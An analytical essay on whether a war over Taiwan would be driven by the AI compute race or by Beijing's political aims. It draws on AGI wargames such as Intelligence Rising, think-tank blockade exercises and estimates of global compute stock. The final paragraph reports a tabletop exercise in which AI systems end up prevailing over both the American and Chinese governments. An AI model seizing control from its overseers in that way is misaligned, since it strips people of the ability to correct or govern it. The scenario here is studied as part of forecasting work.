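A rise in fighting over chips would not be surprising. When the designers built the game in 2019, they thought AI power depended mainly on where the best researchers worked. They write that compute has since become a dominant factor, and that players have arrived knowing more about AI. Players in 2023 had probably read about export controls and shortages of Nvidia chips, unlike players in 2020. Any such rise may therefore reflect what players had been reading as much as anything they discovered during the game.

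### How a game can survive the loss of TSMC

The findings that an invasion sets one side back "significantly" and that Taiwan is "not determinative" may seem to conflict partly because they cover different games. "Not determinative" describes all 43 games, going back to 2020, while the invasions come from the recent ones. If there were five invasions and each decided its game, Taiwan would have been decisive in only 12% of all games, and the general finding would still hold. The facilitators do not report how the games with invasions ended, so an outsider can't rule this out. If this is what happened, the overall finding hides a trend towards Taiwan mattering more.

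The rules also make it hard for Taiwan to decide the outcome. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the original free-form game typically continued until radically transformative AI emerged. Later versions have other possible endings, but building that AI safely is still a way to win, and the designers deliberately made progress faster than their own median estimates. In such a game, an invasion usually happens on the way to AGI. It could decide the result only by eliminating one side or stopping research until the game ended, and facilitators generally ruled that supply shocks slowed research rather than stopped it.

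Lost chips are also easier to make up for in the game than in reality, because a single research score covers researchers, data and compute. A team could therefore respond to a blockade by hiring. The facilitators' examples of ways to build up this score include visas for AI researchers, university scholarships and new research hubs in Europe and Africa. New technology can help too, since developing a general language model earns a team an extra point of talent in the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. An American company could lose points to an invasion and win them back without obtaining any new chips, whereas real researchers would still need processors to train their models.

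Production outside Taiwan is a weaker explanation. The facilitators' assumption that Arizona would soon be producing chips did reduce the harm from losing Taiwan's supply, but they concede that there are few plants outside Taiwan and Arizona would have much less capacity. Games are also too short for new plants to help much. They usually span ten to fourteen years, according to CSER. If a replacement takes the five to seven years that TSMC's chairman cited for a new generation of chips, an invasion halfway through a twelve-year game would leave American companies short of chips until about the end. The Arizona assumption may explain the facilitators' rulings, but it doesn't make them realistic.

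Theft explains more of the outcomes than Taiwan does. The facilitators list the theft of AI models and algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all their games. Late in a game, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI while the other led in cyber power and could steal what it had failed to build. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their defences, but whether a theft succeeded still depended on dice. A theft on the final turn can cancel a lead that took years to build. If China seized TSMC on the third turn and was ahead by the fifth, an American team with enough cyber power could copy the Chinese system. It would still need chips to run the copy, but fewer than it would need to catch up through its own research.

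Even a lead that lasts to the end may not settle the outcome, because more than one team often builds transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe, and a single failure is bad for everyone. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, to use an invented figure, the chance that all of them were safe would be about 34% with three teams deploying and 49% with two. An invasion that pushed one American company out of the race would therefore change the odds a good deal, but the outcome would still depend on the remaining teams' rolls. No team in any of the 43 games chose to delay deployment over an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game.

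Theft and the safety roll together probably explain most of the puzzle, since they can overturn any advantage, however a team got it. But they don't show that the fight over Taiwan was harmless. By the fourth turn, global stability was often close to zero, the point at which everyone loses. An early blockade that lowered stability by a point or two would make a later shock more likely to bring it to zero, and anyone looking back might blame only the later shock. The facilitators also write that military conflict never improved the endgame. It destroyed data centres, deprived teams of researchers and safety work, and gave them a strong reason to rush their systems into use. A war over Taiwan may therefore have contributed to some of the failed safety rolls.

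### Attacks by whichever side is behind

In "quite a few" games, the runner-up attacked to stop the front-runner from reaching transformative AI. The attacker was usually a bloc of a government and a technology company, and could be Chinese or American. In the facilitators' example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is pursuing such a system and hack the company to halt the project or to be able to steal it. In the executive summary of their 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the losing side as using "military actions", so the pattern seems to cover both hacking and armed force. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games, though the paper does not link those cases to any particular motive.

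The facilitators say the runner-up attacks because it expects that, if it does nothing, whoever deploys transformative AI first may gain a decisive advantage and spread its own values through the system. A government with no guarantee of its future autonomy could see this as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety work come to nothing because the country that was behind feared even a safe AGI in its rival's hands and started a conflict to avoid living under that rival's values.

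Sometimes the Chinese team feared an accident. It was more likely to respond with force when the race narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety. An attack meant to prevent an accident would not require any interest in Taiwan's chips.

American attacks are the best reason to think Taiwan is one route to conflict among several. TSMC already supplies American companies, so an American team that has fallen behind gains nothing by seizing its plants. If such teams attack anyway, the pressure must come at least partly from the race itself. The paper does not report how many of the attacks were American, and a handful would be much weaker support than an even split.

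The timing of the attacks is harder to reconcile with this view. A country that expects its rival to deploy AGI within months has little to gain from cutting off future chips, because the rival presumably already has most of the chips it needs. Hacking the project or striking its data centres would work faster. Seizing TSMC makes more sense years earlier, as a way to gain compute or deny it to a competitor. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat military force as one way for the runner-up to slow the leader in the endgame, but they attribute the recent invasions to compute. Those invasions look more like the preventive war that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe than like a last-minute attack. The games may therefore contain two different paths to war, and we can learn little about how common or dangerous one is from evidence about the other.

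The facilitators' preferred remedy is an agreement, made well before AGI arrives, that democratic and non-democratic governments will both keep their autonomy. But few of their games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity defected. Players who expect the other side to cheat have much the same reason to attack as players with no treaty.

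### How far the facilitators and the rules shape the result

Gruetzemacher and colleagues find that Taiwan usually doesn't decide the game, but they admit to pushing the story in particular directions. In their standard example of a blockade, the escalation stays contained. Another facilitator could rule that the same blockade led to a naval war and the loss of both countries' data centres, and Taiwan would then have decided the game even though the players made the same moves. The finding therefore partly reflects what three people considered plausible.

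The choice of teams has a similar effect. Nobody plays Taiwan, TSMC or Japan. In early free-form games, the designers tried other actors and found that those without advanced AI research, or the authority to regulate it, had few moves and little effect on the outcome. This is a doubtful reason to leave out the company that makes the chips, though it may hold for most countries. TSMC's engineers might refuse to work for an occupier, for example, but in the game this happens only if a player or the facilitator thinks of it. The paper acknowledges that supply chain disruptions often come up and that the game has no room to explore them in detail.

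Written goals can also influence play. *agi development role playing game*, a participant's online account, describes a game in which each group receives goals, resources and weaknesses before play. A Chinese team whose goals mention unification with Taiwan would probably behave differently from one whose goals mention only AI, so interpreting an invasion in such a game requires knowing that team's written goals.

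The version of the study published in the journal *Futures* in 2025 covers the same 43 games, and its findings on Taiwan match those in the preprint. Newer rules might change those findings, especially the separate mechanism for compute, but the facilitators give no separate results for games that used it. Separate compute rules should make an invasion more damaging, since a team could no longer make up for lost chips by hiring researchers, but they could also make it less damaging if they gave teams full credit for the chips already in their data centres. Comparing games with and without the compute rules would test the "not determinative" verdict better than another 43 games under the old rules. The study also leaves out games with a "policy tree", a set of options for regulating AI that the designers introduced in 2023, so its recent games are not a full sample of recent play.

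Most of these players came to explore the future of AI, so they had good reason to see Taiwan mainly as a source of chips. The facilitators recognise that Taiwan would be a problem even without its chips. In a footnote on treaties to protect each country's autonomy, they list China's position on Taiwan's sovereignty among the disputes that have so far been impossible to resolve, and they write that nobody knows whether the dangers of AI would change that.

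## The view that a war over Taiwan would start for political reasons

China threatened Taiwan for decades before the island made advanced chips. Lissner and Rapp-Hooper recount in *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan* that the United States signed a defence treaty with Taipei in 1954, partly to prevent increasingly aggressive shelling from the mainland. TSMC did not open until 1987. Many specialists on China therefore expect Beijing to decide for or against war on political and military grounds: its claim to sovereignty, the Communist Party's standing at home, the state of its armed forces and the chance that the United States would fight. On this view, a war would cut off the world's supply of Taiwanese chips, but China would not start it over them. AI exercises may then have the order of events wrong, since a war could come first and lead to an AI crisis.

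### Beijing's stated aims

On 12 November 2026, Xi Jinping called "complete reunification" an "unwavering historical mission" for the Communist Party and a requirement of national rejuvenation, according to Business Standard's *'Reunification is certain'* (2026). Rejuvenation is the party's goal of making China a leading power by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. By including Taiwan in that goal, the party has made reunification a test of its own record, so a leader who appeared to lose Taiwan for good would face political trouble at home. Xi did not mention force, according to bdnews24's *China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026), but Chinese aircraft and warships began a "joint combat readiness patrol" around the island the same day.

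The press accounts of the speech do not mention chips either, but that is weak evidence. Xi was marking the 160th birthday of Sun Yat-sen, a revolutionary whom both sides honour, and was unlikely to discuss semiconductors on that occasion.

Chinese discussion of how to govern the island is more informative. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) describes an August 2024 paper in which scholars at a Xiamen think tank urged Beijing to set up a shadow Taiwanese government immediately. Beijing would have no use for a shadow government if it only wanted to stop Taiwan's fabs. It may not take the scholars' advice, though.

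The timing of China's military drills also suggests political motives. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *Strategic stability without illusions*, Beijing often responds with large exercises around Taiwan to acts by Taipei or foreign governments that it considers escalatory. A recent example is its intense reaction to Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's explicit remarks about a conflict over Taiwan.

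### No date, but several conditions

American intelligence agencies wrote in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification (ODNI, 2026). The agencies expect them to weigh the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's actions and politics, and whether the United States would intervene. In the passage on Taiwan, semiconductors appear only among the things a conflict might disrupt.

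ODNI does not present its list of factors as complete. It also writes that China threatens force partly to counter what Beijing sees as "a U.S. attempt to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise". Chinese leaders could easily count chip controls as part of such an attempt, so the assessment does not rule out a technology motive.

The Washington Times (2026) accused the agencies of minimising the threat. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 and was refining options to take it by "brute force", according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The Pentagon's statement is compatible with the agencies' assessment, since 2027 is a date for readiness. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October that his forces were still working to be ready by then,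 according to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

By then, some American officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It cites two current officials, one former official and another person familiar with the matter, all anonymous. They gave two reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has set back the armed forces and left only two active members, including Xi, on a Central Military Commission that used to have seven. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. One official said "2028 becomes pretty sporty" if President Lai Ching-te's party wins a fourth term in a row.

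Others see a greater risk after 2027. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reports in *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded in its 2026 annual report that the next 24 months could shape relations across the strait for a long time. The commission warned that China might turn to a quarantine or blockade if Xi's military grew stronger while his confidence in political pressure declined. Tseng Wei-feng, a researcher at National Chengchi University in Taipei, sees a possible danger period between Taiwan's election in January 2028 and the inauguration of a new American president a year later. UDN's *美軍再示警2027年中共犯台 學者：福建還不是「戰時小內閣」* also quotes Chang Hung-yuan, another Taiwanese academic, who doubts that Beijing would put officials like the current ones in charge of Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan, just before a war. Fujian's party secretary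 comes from the land ministry and a deputy secretary from banking.

All these forecasts depend on elections and military appointments, and none depends on the progress of AI. David Finkelstein, a retired American army officer, reached a similar result by asking why China has not yet attacked. World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限* lists the six possible reasons he gave in an Asia Society report of December 2026:

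- Beijing still prefers peaceful unification.
- It thinks time is on its side.
- It believes its present methods of pressure are working.
- It fears the political consequences of losing.
- It doubts how well the PLA would fight.
- The United States might intervene.

Finkelstein's list doesn't include chips as a restraint either, so it supports the silicon shield no more than the idea that chips invite an attack. Chips could still affect the last item on the list, because Washington might fight partly to protect its chip supply.

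American resolve was in some doubt in 2026. President Trump called Taiwan a "very good bargaining chip" in May and held back an arms package worth about $14 billion. Lissner and Rapp-Hooper argue that Beijing will be increasingly tempted to pressure the island by means short of war if it concludes that American commitment is weakening. They think that conclusion would be wrong, because American interests in Taiwan are growing. Foreign Policy's *Beijing Prefers Peace to Force on Taiwan* (2026) rejects the view that China is a "tactical predator" ready to strike whenever the United States is distracted, for instance by its war with Iran. China might still exploit American weakness without having planned to, particularly in a crisis that began for some other reason.

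### Could a war come before the race to AGI?

The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, whose author claims no expertise on China, argues that a war could start before either government pays serious attention to AGI. The first of its two premises is that the risk of war over the next few years is substantial for reasons unrelated to AI. China is building barges that work as temporary harbours and practising landings with civilian ferries, and its frequent exercises could quickly turn into a blockade. Xi, who was 72 when the essay appeared, may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime, and Chinese leaders may fear that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken them later.

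The other premise is that AGI may take longer than many people expected when *AI 2027* came out. Some of that scenario's forecasters later moved their median date for superhuman AI into the 2030s. When people expected explosive AI progress in 2027, a war unrelated to AI seemed unlikely to start first, but several more years would leave much more time for one.

The author took the odds of an invasion from Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money. Bettors there put the chance at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought 22% was a little high and had bet against it. Xi's age dates these figures to between June 2025 and June 2026, before American officials gave their more reassuring view of 2027. The figures imply a chance of about 19% in 2028 and 2029 if 2027 passes without an invasion (15 divided by 78), so the bettors did not treat 2027 as especially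 dangerous. They were probably not counting blockades, which would make some kind of conflict more likely than either figure suggests.

A simple formula shows how much depends on each premise. Let w be the yearly chance of an invasion, and g the yearly chance that one of the two governments starts to treat AGI as decisive. If both stay constant and neither affects the other, the invasion comes first with a probability of roughly

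w / (w + g)

The 37% figure, spread over about four years, is equivalent to a w of about 11%. If g is 20%, which is an invented number, the invasion would come first about 35% of the time. If w were only 3%, that would fall to 13%. The essay's conclusion therefore still holds with a much lower estimate of the risk of war, though in a weaker form.

Estimating g is harder, as is judging whether the event has already happened. The White House planning that Jake Sullivan described began in 2022, long before the essay appeared. But the argument is about a president or a Chinese leader risking a war over AGI, which goes far beyond planning by officials. The author also concedes that readers who are confident of rapid progress towards superhuman AI before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

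The essay criticises AI forecasters for treating a war over Taiwan as a product of the AI race. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders consider an attack only because of the American lead in compute. Another scenario has China blockading Taiwan as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts don't mention a possible conflict. The author accepts that a model may leave out outside shocks, but wants forecasters to say so clearly, estimate how likely the shocks are and produce separate AI timelines for a world at war. This is reasonable, because a median date for AGI means something different if it allows for a war than if it assumes peace.

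The author suggests that a war over sovereignty could become a war over AGI if leaders grasped AGI's importance while they were fighting. They might then attack fabs and data centres, start secret national AI projects or assassinate researchers, with little room left for safety work or agreements. Heavy sabotage on both sides could also delay AGI considerably. In the usual exercise, players lose trust because of AI and then fight. In this scenario, they would begin the AI race with no trust left and with orders of battle and target lists already prepared.

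Readers of the essay pointed out that Taiwan might take steps of its own. One noted that it had a secret nuclear weapons programme until the late 1980s and now makes cruise missiles that could reach targets in China. Another replied that any new attempt to build nuclear weapons would make war very likely. Neither wrote as an expert, but a crisis of this kind could easily start without any change in AI.

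### Exercises that begin with China's political aims

In August 2025, 25 experts met at Syracuse University and spent two days planning a campaign against Taiwan from Beijing's side. About half of them specialised in the Chinese military or the Communist Party. Michaels and Williams (2025), in *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China’s Perspective*, report that the players debated three courses of action most:

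- a limited missile barrage followed by an ultimatum, with no invasion
- gradual escalation that avoids attacking American forces
- an opening assault that cripples American forces and leaves Taiwan isolated.

Many players at first expected China to begin with a surprise attack on American bases. Once they had to plan as China's leaders, they saw little reason to start a war with the United States that they might avoid. They thought China would most plausibly combine precision strikes on Taiwan's military with generous surrender terms, including local autonomy and the survival of democratic institutions. But they doubted that Taiwan would believe such an offer after China's crackdown in Hong Kong. They also disagreed about whether China would choose a blockade, and whether it needed to act this decade or could wait.

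Michaels and Williams do not mention chips or AI. Their players looked for a way to make Taiwan surrender and then govern it, which would be an odd approach for a country that mainly wanted to cut off American compute. But the organisers had asked how much force would compel surrender without bringing in the United States, and what terms Taipei might accept. Those questions gave players little reason to discuss Nvidia's supply chain. Players in an AI game similarly have little reason to discuss political issues such as Hong Kong.

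Vermilion, a site about China, published a hostile line-by-line review, *Struggling Through the Problem Set*. Its analysts saw no sign of Taiwanese participants and considered the plan for limited force unrealistic, because missiles would have to get through dense air defences and Washington would see the fighting as the start of a full campaign. China also used heavy force from the outset against Korea in 1950, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. These are good objections to the players' preferred method of attack, but they do not dispute the motive. Vermilion also describes a Chinese leadership pursuing unification, though more violently than the players planned.

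In the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) paper *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict*, Boyd, Gady and Nouwens (2023) wrote three scenarios in which China attacks and asked a workshop of experts how plausible they were.

| Year | Why China acts | How Beijing sees the technology race | What China does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Its newest aircraft carrier explodes and sinks near Taiwan, and the public blames Taipei | No clear advantage for either side | Blockade |
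| 2032 | Xi is near the end of his last term and fears permanent American bases on Taiwan | The United States is clearly ahead | Strikes on American bases and a full invasion |
| 2037 | Xi's successor wants to make his mark, and Washington looks unlikely to fight | China is clearly ahead | Missile and air strikes until Taipei surrenders |

Access to chips is not a motive in any of the three stories. The experts thought China in 2027 would want a quick political win and could still back down. They found the sudden invasion in 2032 atypical, and expected a cautious leadership to try a blockade first, then strikes, and to invade only if both failed. Because all three stories start with China deciding to use force, the workshop could judge how China might reach that decision but not how likely it is to do so.

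### When the motives combine

The 2032 scenario only partly fits this view. Chinese AI research is going badly, partly because leading researchers have been caught up in purges, and the PLA fears that the United States will have far better AI-enabled forces by mid-century. This adds to the feeling that unification is "now or never". Boyd and colleagues conclude that new technology is unlikely to cause a war by itself, but that China could wait if it expects a lead or hurry if it expects to fall behind.

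The best reply to a purely political account is probably that Beijing could want Taiwan for reasons of sovereignty and still choose the year of an attack because of AI. If political motives had already brought Beijing close to war, a small AI motive could be enough to make it attack, as in the earlier inequality. It would then make little sense to ask which motive was the real one, but it would still matter whether removing the AI motive could have prevented the war.

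Some kinds of evidence would help to distinguish political motives from those related to AI. If politics dominates, Chinese pressure should rise after Taiwanese elections, arms sales and statements by foreign leaders. If AI matters much, pressure should also rise after new export controls or signs of an American breakthrough, even when Taiwanese politics is quiet. In a crisis, an ultimatum about Taiwan's status would suggest a political motive, while one about chip exports would point to AI. Sparing the fabs and courting local politicians would suggest that China planned to govern the island. Early strikes on the fabs' power supply would suggest that it wanted to deny the chips to its rivals.

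The evidence so far mostly supports the view that a war would start for political reasons. The drills Toda describes follow political events, and in the summer of 2026 China sent dozens of coast guard ships to waters east of Taiwan to assert its jurisdiction there, according to World Journal. But these actions are pressure short of war, and a government that uses drills to respond to political slights could still go to war for another reason. Nobody has yet seen how Beijing would behave if it believed a rival was about to build AGI.

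### Letting the Taiwan crisis arrive first

Designers of AGI exercises could reflect this view by sometimes starting the Taiwan crisis themselves. In Intelligence Rising, a crisis usually follows from what the teams do about AI or chips. A facilitator could instead roll a die before each turn and announce a crisis on a 1, regardless of what the players had done. The trigger could be an election result, an arms sale or a sunken ship. In a game of five two-year turns, the chance of at least one such crisis would be about 60%. Over the same ten years, an 11% yearly chance of war would give about a two-thirds chance, and a 3% yearly chance about a quarter, so a designer can choose the odds to match a stated estimate.

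A game with an outside shock would show how an AI race develops between governments that are already fighting. Players would have to decide whether to keep sharing safety research, how to use their remaining compute and whether data centres had become military targets. To test the essay's idea that leaders might realise AGI's importance mid-war, the facilitator would also have to hide the game's purpose, because people who sign up for an AGI exercise already know that AGI matters in it. Players could instead be given a Taiwan crisis in which AI was one item in a long briefing and its importance became clear only later.

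Designers could also test the players' motives by having some groups play a version in which the leading-edge fabs are in Japan and Taiwan makes nothing special. Chinese teams that had been fighting for the island would attack Taiwan just as often in this version, while teams that had been fighting for the chips would nearly stop. Designers could then see how many of their Taiwan crises happened because the fabs were there, though the comparison would not be direct evidence about Beijing.

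## How much a blockade of Taiwan would slow AI, and for whom

A crisis over sovereignty or over chips would affect AI developers in the same way, by reducing the number of new processors leaving Taiwan. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator represents a blockade by lowering the American companies' research score. The size of that drop should depend mainly on how long the fabs can run once imports stop and how many chips are already in the world's data centres.

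### From inspections to a blockade

China could begin with a quarantine, in which coast guard ships stop and inspect cargo in the name of law enforcement. A blockade, by contrast, closes ports by military force and is an act of war. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, stressed this difference at *Report Launch* (2025), an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Because Beijing claims Taiwan, it could call even very military behaviour a quarantine. Swift thought it might justify one by citing breaches of Chinese law on making or exporting chips.

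The event presented 26 war games about a blockade in 2028. Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, the report on those games, sets out four levels of Chinese escalation:

- Coast guard and militia crews board and seize merchant ships without opening fire.
- Submarines and mines attack ships outside Taiwan's territorial waters.
- Chinese forces openly attack merchant ships and their escorts at sea.
- China attacks Taiwan itself, American forces and possibly Japan.

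Taiwan first has to decide whether to let ships submit to Chinese inspection. If it does, fuel and chemicals can keep arriving, but China controls what enters the island and can later withhold what the fabs need. If it refuses, it can keep its forces close to home or send them out to attack the boarding parties. In the games, Taiwan could defeat China's coast guard and militia alone. It could not cope with submarines and mines, which destroyed 40% of inbound ships even when Taiwan fought as hard as it could and the United States sent munitions. The United States then had to fight or accept Taiwan's surrender on China's terms.

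China might start even more quietly. In the summer of 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing, ran an exercise called "Energy Siege" with a research centre at Taipei's National Chengchi University. FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025) describes five teams: China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan, and a combined team for Australia, Britain and the European Union. The China team pressed Qatar to delay gas deliveries, spread rumours of blackouts and tampered with the power grid's controls while its coast guard patrolled around the island. No team directly challenged China. The Taiwan team warned its main customers that chips might run short. The American team offered replacement gas, which it thought could ship within 72 hours, but wanted Taiwanese investment in return.

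The next two scenarios both started from that point. In one, American warships escorted gas tankers to Taiwan, and China turned to hacking and to threats against shipping companies instead of fighting the US Navy. In the other, the United States and its allies issued a joint statement but offered no escorts. Taiwan rationed power, and the facilitator judged that Beijing had the advantage. The organisers chose the American response in both scenarios, so the exercise compares the effects of two policies but doesn't show which one Washington would choose.

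A RAND exercise, described in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), looked at the same choice from the chip buyers' side. The players came from Congress, the executive branch and industries that depend on chips. Both scenarios opened with a quarantine. In the first, Taiwan unified with China peacefully and its fabs kept working under Chinese control. Industry players wanted to keep buying from them, while government players wanted immediate restrictions. In the second, Taiwan resisted and the supply of the best chips almost disappeared. Both groups then wanted the government to allocate the rest.

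The organisers had ruled out war, so in the second scenario the American side could either stop supporting Taiwan's resistance to get chips flowing again, or keep supporting it and accept a global depression. These rules make surrender look more likely than it may be. But the exercise does show why a government that urgently wants chips for AI might be tempted to let Beijing win. That may be the quickest way to get them, although Beijing could then decide who gets the next batch.

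### How long the fabs could run

A fab runs day and night, and a wafer typically spends around three months in it, so a power failure can ruin a lot of unfinished work. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, according to *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Domino Theory reports that gas provided about 47% of Taiwan's electricity that year, and gas and coal together 78%. Nearly all of this fuel comes by sea. Gas is the biggest weakness because Taiwan can store so little of it. Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* put the reserve at 11 days.

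Fabs also need imported materials that Taiwan can't replace with its own. They use helium to cool wafers and to keep reactive gases away from them, and the Persian Gulf supplies around a third of the world's helium. Some chemicals and gases expire, which limits how long even a large stockpile can last. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported in 2024 that a blockade of more than three months could stop the fabs for this reason. The machines need imported spare parts too, and a fab can't finish a wafer if the machine for one essential step is broken.

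The table combines these limits with results from the exercises. The dates for coal and oil are ranges because the war game report and the launch briefing differ.

| Time without imports | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | Players in charge of energy prepare to shut down export industries | FDD |
| About day 10 | Gas runs out | Cancian |
| Weeks 7 to 9 | Coal runs out, and electricity falls to about 20% of normal | Cancian; CSIS |
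| About month 3 | Some fab chemicals and gases expire | Digitimes |
| Weeks 20 to 26 | Oil runs out, and electricity falls to about 16% | Cancian; CSIS |

If a blockade cut Taiwan's electricity supply to 20% of normal, TSMC would need two-fifths of it, because the company normally uses 8% of the island's electricity. The reduced supply would cover only emergency services, so to keep TSMC running the government would have to take power from hospitals and water pumps. The choice would be less stark earlier in a blockade. FDD estimates that cutting gas deliveries to a trickle would halve the grid's capacity, and TSMC would then need 16% of the remainder.

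Forecasts differ on how Taipei would ration power. Epoch AI expects fabs to be the last industrial customers to lose it. An anonymous source told the Taipei Times that the government could protect the chip industry and leave others exposed, though the state utility, Taipower, said it gives chipmakers no priority. Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* concludes from its modelling that priority would protect leading-edge production at first but not through a long shortage. That seems the most plausible forecast. The exercise players who were ready to close export industries within a week may have moved faster than a real government would, since they did not have to deal with TSMC's customers.

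The 2026 war with Iran partly tested how Taiwan would cope with a blockade. It mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for Qatar's gas and helium. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) describes it as a stress test for Taiwan in which public energy companies bore significant extra costs. TSMC still reported a record profit for the third quarter. Its electricity bill in 2024 was under 3% of its revenue, so it can outbid almost anyone while fuel is still for sale. But a blockade would keep out fuel from every supplier, at any price.

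Finished chips are light enough to leave by plane, so a naval blockade might not stop exports while the fabs were still working. To stop them, China would also have to close the airspace, which would mean threatening civilian aircraft. For AI, blocking imports of fuel and chemicals may therefore matter more than blocking outgoing ships.

### If convoys get through

In the CSIS games, each turn covered a week and most of the work went into modelling which cargo ships arrived. After every turn, the organisers calculated how much electricity Taiwan could produce. They fixed the level of escalation in 21 games and let the players choose it in the other five. (The launch briefing says 19 fixed games, but only 21 brings the total to 26.)

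In one example, China attacked shipping at sea while American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys from Japan. Taiwan and the United States together lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Taiwan's electricity supply fell as low as 35% of normal, then recovered fully by week 20. If the fabs got their power back on that schedule, they would need up to three more months to fill their production lines with new wafers. AI companies might then be short of Taiwanese chips for about seven months.

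Players who could choose their own level of violence often raised it in small steps. Two of the five games ended in general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. At that level of violence, China could bombard Taiwan's power grid, and fuel convoys would no longer solve the power shortage. The games excluded nuclear weapons and assumed that Taiwan would resist. They tracked electricity and cargo but not chips, so estimating the effect on AI takes a further step.

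### Compute stock and compute flow

A blockade would stop most of the flow of compute, the new processing power that goes into service each month. The stock, the processing power already installed, would remain because data centres outside Taiwan would keep running. As an invented example, suppose the world has a stock of 100 and adds 6 a month, all from Taiwan.

| After nine months | Stock | Shortfall |
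|---|---|---|
| No blockade | 154 | none |
| Blockade, no chips on their way | 100 | 35% |
| Blockade, two months of chips already shipped | 112 | 27% |

The effect on a project that runs throughout those nine months is smaller, because the gap opens gradually. The average stock over the period would be 127 without a blockade and 100 with one, or about 111 if two months of chips had already left Taiwan. A developer with a constant share of the world's compute would have 21% less to work with under a blockade, or 13% less if those chips had already left.

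A short halt matters even less. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) held an online game about one in April 2021. According to CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022), 30 people from government, industry and civil society played as the United States, China and Taiwan. In the opening scenario, corrupted code stopped production at three TSMC plants for two months, causing a global shortage, and nobody knew whether it was an attack. The teams then made four moves of one year each. CNAS ran the game once and calls the result merely indicative. CNAS also assumed the halt in the scenario, so the game is not evidence that hackers could cause one.

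In the invented example, two months without any Taiwanese chips would leave a stock of 142 after nine months, 8% below the normal path. The same halt would hurt a phone maker far more, because it needs a new chip for every phone it sells, while an AI company can keep using last year's processors.

Current figures make a long blockade look worse than the invented ones do. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI chips passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the stock had tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of those were new that year. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued, the stock would grow by 25 million in 2026 to about 40 million, and by the end of the year it would be growing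 by 3.2 million, or 8%, a month.

Production outside Taiwan is harder to estimate, but its share is probably small, because TSMC's plants in Taiwan do nearly all leading-edge fabrication and packaging, according to Epoch AI. The next table assumes, as a rough guess, that 5% of new compute would still be produced during a blockade starting at the end of 2026. Stocks are in millions of H100 equivalents, with a decimal place only so that readers can check the sums.

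| After nine months | Additions keep growing | Additions stay at 3.2 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Stock without a blockade | 81.2 | 68.6 |
| Stock with a blockade | 42.1 (48% lower) | 41.4 (40% lower) |
| Stock with a blockade, two months of chips already shipped | 48.6 (40% lower) | 47.5 (31% lower) |

Doubling the share made elsewhere to 10% would only lower the 48% to 46%. The growth rate has a much larger effect. On the recent trend, the world's stock doubles about every nine months, so a nine-month halt would set it back roughly nine months, or somewhat longer because TSMC would not have expanded during the halt. These calculations ignore chips wearing out, which would lower every figure.

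They also treat the world's compute as one pool, although Epoch AI notes that much of it is not in the hands of the top AI companies. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. A company growing at that rate would need 2.8 times as much after nine months. If it began with a tenth of a stock of 40 million (again an invented figure), it would need 28% of the frozen total. It could rent the extra capacity from other users, or the US government could order them to give it up. For the first several months, a blockade might barely slow the leading American AI project while making compute scarce and expensive for everyone else. This supports the finding from Intelligence Rising that losing Taiwan usually slows research without deciding the outcome of the game.

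### When missiles hit the data centres

A blockade would matter more if existing chips were destroyed too. This happened in a tabletop exercise by the AI Futures Project, according to a player's later account. The exercise began about nine months before superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. China's leaders were competent and considered both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable, but they had too little leverage to win an agreement to pause. At one point conventional missiles destroyed data centres containing much of the world's compute, which suddenly made Taiwan's output more valuable. In the end, the AI systems prevailed over both the American and Chinese governments.

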